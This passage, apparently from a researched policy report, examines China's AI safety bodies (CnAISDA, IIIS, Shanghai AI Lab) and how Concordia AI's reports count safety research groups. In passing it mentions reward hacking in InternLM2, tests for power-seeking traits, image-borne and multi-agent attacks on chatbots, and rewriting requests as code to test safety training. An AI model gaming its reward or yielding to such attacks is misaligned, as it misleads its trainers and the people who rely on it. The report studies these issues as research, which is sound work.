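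By October 2025 the same three researchers were more critical. They wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global risks, and that frontier safety remained secondary to economic growth in Chinese policy. They described the association as more of an engagement platform than the supervision system the Third Plenum had seemed to promise.

### The 2025 conference and the company commitments

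Singer and colleagues had proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The association had a prominent place there and organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first time one of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety. Yao, Xue, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology.

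At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed government backing. Huo's statement left unclear what the support consists of and whether CnAISDA answers to any ministry.

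The main product of the plenary was a revised set of safety commitments for companies. The original dates from December 2024, when 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed six promises drawn up by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. The firms agreed to:

- fund dedicated safety teams;
- test their models, for example by red-teaming;
- protect their data;
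- secure their software and hardware;
- be more open to outside oversight;
- advance research on frontier safety.

The version released under CnAISDA's name kept the first five promises. The sixth became broader and added language on assessing misuse in high-risk settings, but it no longer specifically mentioned AI agents or embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines). A new seventh promise committed companies to international dialogue on safety.

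It is unclear how many companies support the new text. Concordia AI reported that five companies, including ZTE and Vivo, had joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers reported that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were absent from the second round. The reports may differ because the published list kept the original signatories whether or not they endorsed the revision.

The commitments are voluntary and much vaguer than those international developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would act. But by October 2025, none of the Chinese firms that signed the stricter Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. By July 2025, CAICT had published summaries of 43 practices for carrying out the domestic commitments, though Concordia AI found these too generic to reveal much about what any one company does. CnAISDA's contribution was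 to bring CAICT's project to a wider audience.

### What changed in 2026

CnAISDA was less visible at the next global summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a smaller Chinese delegation with fewer announcements than in Paris, perhaps partly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Two I-AIIG researchers contributed to the summit's working groups, one of them as part of the official delegation. I-AIIG's own account (2026) presented them as its staff and did not mention CnAISDA, which was a missed opportunity for an association whose main purpose is to represent China abroad.

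CnAISDA was still active in March, when its experts joined a meeting at I-AIIG with the Safe AI Forum. Visiting researchers there presented designs for international agreements on extreme risks and ways to verify compliance. I-AIIG (2026) did not name the CnAISDA experts, so it's unclear whether anyone from IIIS attended.

The clearest evidence of a role for IIIS is a closed-door workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure that CnAISDA organised on 18 July at the 2026 World AI Conference. IIIS co-hosted it with I-AIIG, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the UK, the United States, Singapore and India.

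According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao opened the workshop and reported progress by "the Tsinghua team" on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Wei then gave a talk on safety benchmarking, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety capabilities.

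This link is stronger than those from 2025 because IIIS took part under its own name and its vice dean presented technical work. It suggests that safety evaluation is becoming more than an occasional interest at IIIS. But I-AIIG credited the benchmarks to a Tsinghua team, not specifically to IIIS, and gave no results. CnAISDA's role was to provide the meeting.

CnAISDA's leading figures influence Chinese standards too, but through other institutions. Two of its leaders, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, help run the AI Safety Working Group, which belongs to the national standards committee TC260. TC260 also produced the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out in September.

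### Which of the 2025 criticisms still hold?

CnAISDA's most serious weakness is still its lack of independent testing. Asia Society wrote in mid-2026 that CnAISDA does not evaluate models itself, but this adds little new evidence because its source was the 2025 study by Singer and colleagues. The July workshop also suggests that CnAISDA does no testing of its own, since the evaluation work that speakers presented came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab.

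Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 conference, thinks critics who complain that China has no single institute may have been looking for the wrong thing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, he describes a deliberate division of labour, in which Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. That is a fair answer, but as Triolo acknowledges, it doesn't solve the problem of independence. Shanghai AI Lab develops its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to a competitor's model before release.

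His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin is more doubtful about the priorities of developers and regulators. Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still concentrate on controlling information. Loss of control was getting more attention in some safety institutions but was largely absent from the developers' priorities. If that is right, Yao and his colleagues have built a platform but have had less success persuading the companies whose models would have to change.

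How CnAISDA is organised also remains unclear. In July 2026 I-AIIG still described it as a "collaborative network" and listed the same eight founders, but did not mention a director, a budget or a new legal status. Huo's statement settled whether the government supports the association, but not what authority the association has.

Asia Society notes that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. It also points to a mismatch in the AI dialogue that followed the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, because the United States has a government centre that tests models, while CnAISDA is a network whose members test them separately. Asia Society thinks the talks could push China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give them more power.

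## How do Concordia AI's reports describe IIIS, Yao and the others?

Concordia AI has published four editions of its *State of AI Safety in China* report, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The 2024 edition describes Yao as a convener of international dialogues and lists Shanghai AI Lab and two Tsinghua groups among the country's key safety research groups. Its slides don't mention IIIS. The omission partly reflects what IIIS works on, and partly how Concordia decides what counts as safety research.

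The reports cover more than research. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on one of the editions, Ng also lists national policy, China's positions abroad, expert and public opinion, and industry practices. A person or institution can therefore be prominent in one chapter and missing from another.

### The first edition

The October 2023 edition came out shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Brian Tse shared it with other attendees. Its executive summary doesn't name Yao, IIIS, I-AIIG or Shanghai AI Lab, and it mentions BAAI only for its annual conference. According to Concordia, severe AI risks were not yet a common enough topic in 2020 for a dedicated discussion at that conference or the World AI Conference. By 2023, they had been discussed in depth at BAAI's conference.

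Concordia counted at least 13 notable Chinese labs that had published preprints on AI safety over the previous year. Some researchers had written safety tests for Chinese language models, but the tests didn't focus on dangerous capabilities. Seven months later Concordia found that this was changing, and cited SALAD-Bench and a Tianjin University test for traits such as power-seeking.

### How Concordia counted in 2024

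For the second edition Concordia set a much higher bar for listing a research group. It worked in four steps:

1. It collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It kept only those on frontier AI, mainly large models and AI models for scientific research.
2. It sorted them by subject: alignment (making a model's behaviour beneficial), robustness (resistance to outside interference), systemic safety (wider risks such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse) and monitoring (testing models or explaining how they work inside).
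3. It took the last two or three names on each paper as the "anchor authors", the people who had probably guided the research.
4. It called a group "key" if at least one of its researchers had anchored three or more of the papers.

Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 such papers a month over the latest six months, up from an average of 6 a month over the previous seven. That works out to about 130 papers in the dataset.

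Eleven groups passed the test, down from 13 in the first edition. Concordia dropped five groups for publishing too little relevant work, merged two Tsinghua groups that had the same leader, and added four new ones, so the lower count doesn't mean that the field had shrunk. The text of the slides names ten of the eleven: seven at universities, one each at ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia, and Shanghai AI Lab. IIIS isn't among them, but the full list is in a separate database, so the slides alone don't show whether IIIS is the eleventh.

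Concordia also checked whether the people leading the safety work had strong research records. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had a best-paper award or nomination from a major machine learning conference, or ranked among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would be good, but admitted that such measures are incomplete and lag behind events. The measures also reflect good research of any kind, not just safety research. Yao's Turing Award wouldn't have helped IIIS, because the check applied only to people who had anchored safety papers.

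### Where each body appears in 2024

| Body or person | Technical research | Dialogues, policy and industry |
|---|---|---|
| IIIS | Not among the ten groups named | Not mentioned |
| Andrew Yao | Not mentioned | Co-convener of IDAIS |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Key group | Safety practices for its own model |
| BAAI | Not among the ten groups named | Leaders signed an IDAIS statement |
| I-AIIG | Not among the ten groups named | Xue Lan signed an IDAIS statement |
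| Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab (THUNLP) | Key group, new in 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Huang Minlie's groups at Tsinghua | Key group | Not mentioned |
| CnAISDA | Did not yet exist | Did not yet exist |

Tsinghua does well in the count even without IIIS. Huang Minlie led the safety work at both the Conversational AI group (CoAI) and the Foundation Model Research Center, so Concordia treats them as one. The notable papers include work by two more Tsinghua teams. The Statistical AI and Learning Group and the company RealAI studied how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V resisted attacks hidden in images. The group also used a virtual team of chatbots to build an attack on systems of several AI agents. Researchers at the Institute for AI Industry Research argued that developers must simultaneously align agents with what people want, how the agent's environment behaves, and the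 agent's own limits of time and money.

Concordia lists Yao, without an affiliation, as one of the scientists who convened IDAIS. Such dialogues were rare at the time. Concordia found eight AI dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, but only two focused on frontier safety, and the participants were mostly experts in foreign policy and military affairs. Concordia credits Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun, but not Yao, with taking the warnings to party audiences. Gao wrote about possible human extinction in party newspapers, and Zhu raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of the national political advisory body.

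The reports mention BAAI mostly through its leaders. Its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, was one of several experts who wanted companies to devote a minimum share of staff or funding to safety. They suggested 10% to 20%, well below the third that Zhang had endorsed at IDAIS. When Premier Li Qiang toured AI labs in early 2024, the public materials mentioned safety only briefly, on one of BAAI's presentation slides.

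Concordia was more critical of Shanghai AI Lab than the label "key group" suggests. The Lab's researchers had found a way to test whether a model's safety training still held by rewriting ordinary requests as computer code. But the Lab said it had reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, in its own model, InternLM2, and didn't explain how it had measured this. Concordia also noted that the Lab had tested InternLM2 mainly for performance and not against safety benchmarks, although it had just published two such benchmarks.

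### How the rule treats a theory institute

In one year, the staff of a hypothetical institute for theoretical computer science publish 40 papers on algorithms and cryptography and three on the safety of large models. Researcher A anchors two of the safety papers, and researcher B anchors the third. Meanwhile, the dean co-founds an international dialogue and signs two statements on catastrophic risk.

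Concordia's dataset excludes the 40 theory papers because they don't study frontier models. It includes the three safety papers, but the institute isn't a key group because nobody has anchored three. The dean's diplomacy doesn't count either, because a joint statement isn't a research paper. The institute would have made the list with the same output if A had also been the second-to-last author on B's paper.

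IIIS probably missed the 2024 list. *Nuclear Deployed* came out nine months after the 2024 dataset closed. Even if it and *Course-Correction* had both fallen within the period, and Xu Wei had counted as an anchor on each, he would have been one paper short of the threshold. Other IIIS staff may have anchored papers too, however.

The rule also favours groups built around one productive senior researcher. Three colleagues who each anchor two papers don't qualify, even though they produce six between them.

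### What the count leaves out

Concordia acknowledges that its focus on frontier models excludes many safety papers on smaller ones. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, makes up a small share of the dataset partly because researchers do much of it on smaller models.

Theoretical work is less likely to be counted, since a proof may not involve any particular model. Concordia's count would therefore omit some of the research most relevant to Yao's worry about missing guarantees. IIIS's work on secure computation is even less likely to be counted, because Concordia also excludes most of what it classes as security.

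A count of papers can't measure influence on policy either. In January 2024, between the first two IDAIS meetings, Li Qiang spoke at Davos about red lines that AI must not cross. Concordia reports the speech and the meetings separately and doesn't claim that one led to the other. They may well be unconnected, but any influence Yao and his colleagues had would have to show up in evidence of this kind.

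IAPS's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* instead groups Chinese bodies by the functions that the British and American safety institutes perform. It counts testing models as technical research, whether or not the work leads to a paper, so it includes CAICT, which tests models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". CAICT isn't among the ten groups named in Concordia's slides. A foreign institute looking for a testing partner would find IAPS's list more useful, though it would need to check what the tests are for.

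### The 2026 edition

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the fourth edition and an interactive website on 14 July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives some of the edition's main figures. Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

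The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* takes a similar figure from Concordia's online database, 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, and describes a more than tenfold rise from a couple a month in 2023. That starting point looks low, since the 2024 edition gives an average of 6 a month for mid-2023. From that baseline, the rise is still about eight- to tenfold. Shanghai AI Lab's share alone would be five or six papers in a month like April 2026, about as many as all Chinese groups together published each month in mid-2023.

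The growth in key groups from 11 to 28 is harder to interpret because monthly output had nearly quadrupled since the 2024 edition. If Concordia kept the threshold at three papers, it is now easier to meet, and a place on the list means less. The share of groups at universities has stayed roughly the same. These totals don't show whether IIIS has become more active, because growth across Chinese universities could have happened with or without it.

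CnAISDA was founded too late to appear in the first two editions, but the 2024 slides include five of its eight founders: Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. They do not include Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter only that the association was "framed" as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, which leaves open whether the comparison is accurate.

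### Concordia as observer and participant

Concordia takes part in the field it describes. In the first edition, it cited BAAI's 2023 conference as a sign that severe risks had become a mainstream topic in China. Concordia had co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment at that conference. BAAI did choose to host these discussions, but they are weaker evidence of a spontaneous shift in Chinese opinion if the organisation reporting the shift helped to arrange them.

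The 2024 edition also assesses a body in which Concordia has a role. Concordia judged that the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China had been the alliance's most active body on frontier safety. It also reported, in a list of its own achievements, that it had become the committee's deputy chief expert. Tse, who co-wrote the edition with Jason Zhou and Kwan Yee Ng, signed an IDAIS statement the following year. Concordia also reports on Shanghai AI Lab, now its partner on a risk framework, and on I-AIIG. The Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, and I-AIIG's dean, Xue Lan, featured in Concordia's safety forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026.

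Concordia disclosed in 2024 that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said that none of these engagements related to the report and that no government or political group funded it. Concordia didn't name the companies on the disclosure slide. This is a weakness because the report assesses the safety practices of firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group, and readers can't tell from the slide whether any of them are clients.

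Consulting income may be hard to avoid, though. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk that China has little philanthropy for independent safety researchers, who have "basically no money". Commercial safety organisations therefore depend on paying customers. Foreign charities can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a local partner.

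All this gives Concordia some reason to present Chinese safety work as serious and growing. The paper counts are least exposed to that bias, because Concordia published its dataset and its rule, and anyone can repeat the count. Its broader judgements, such as a "growing convergence of views" among major powers, are harder to check. But the 2024 edition is hardly promotional. Concordia wrote that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months, that companies' internal ethics practices were largely opaque, and that Ant Group's claim to have nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff working on ethics was hard to verify.

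Concordia's reliability matters more now that foreign developers consult it directly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) describes an October 2026 visit to OpenAI, where a Concordia delegation briefed staff on China's approach to safety. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia can partly answer the second question from its own data, but a count of research papers is little help with the first, which depends on the Chinese government.
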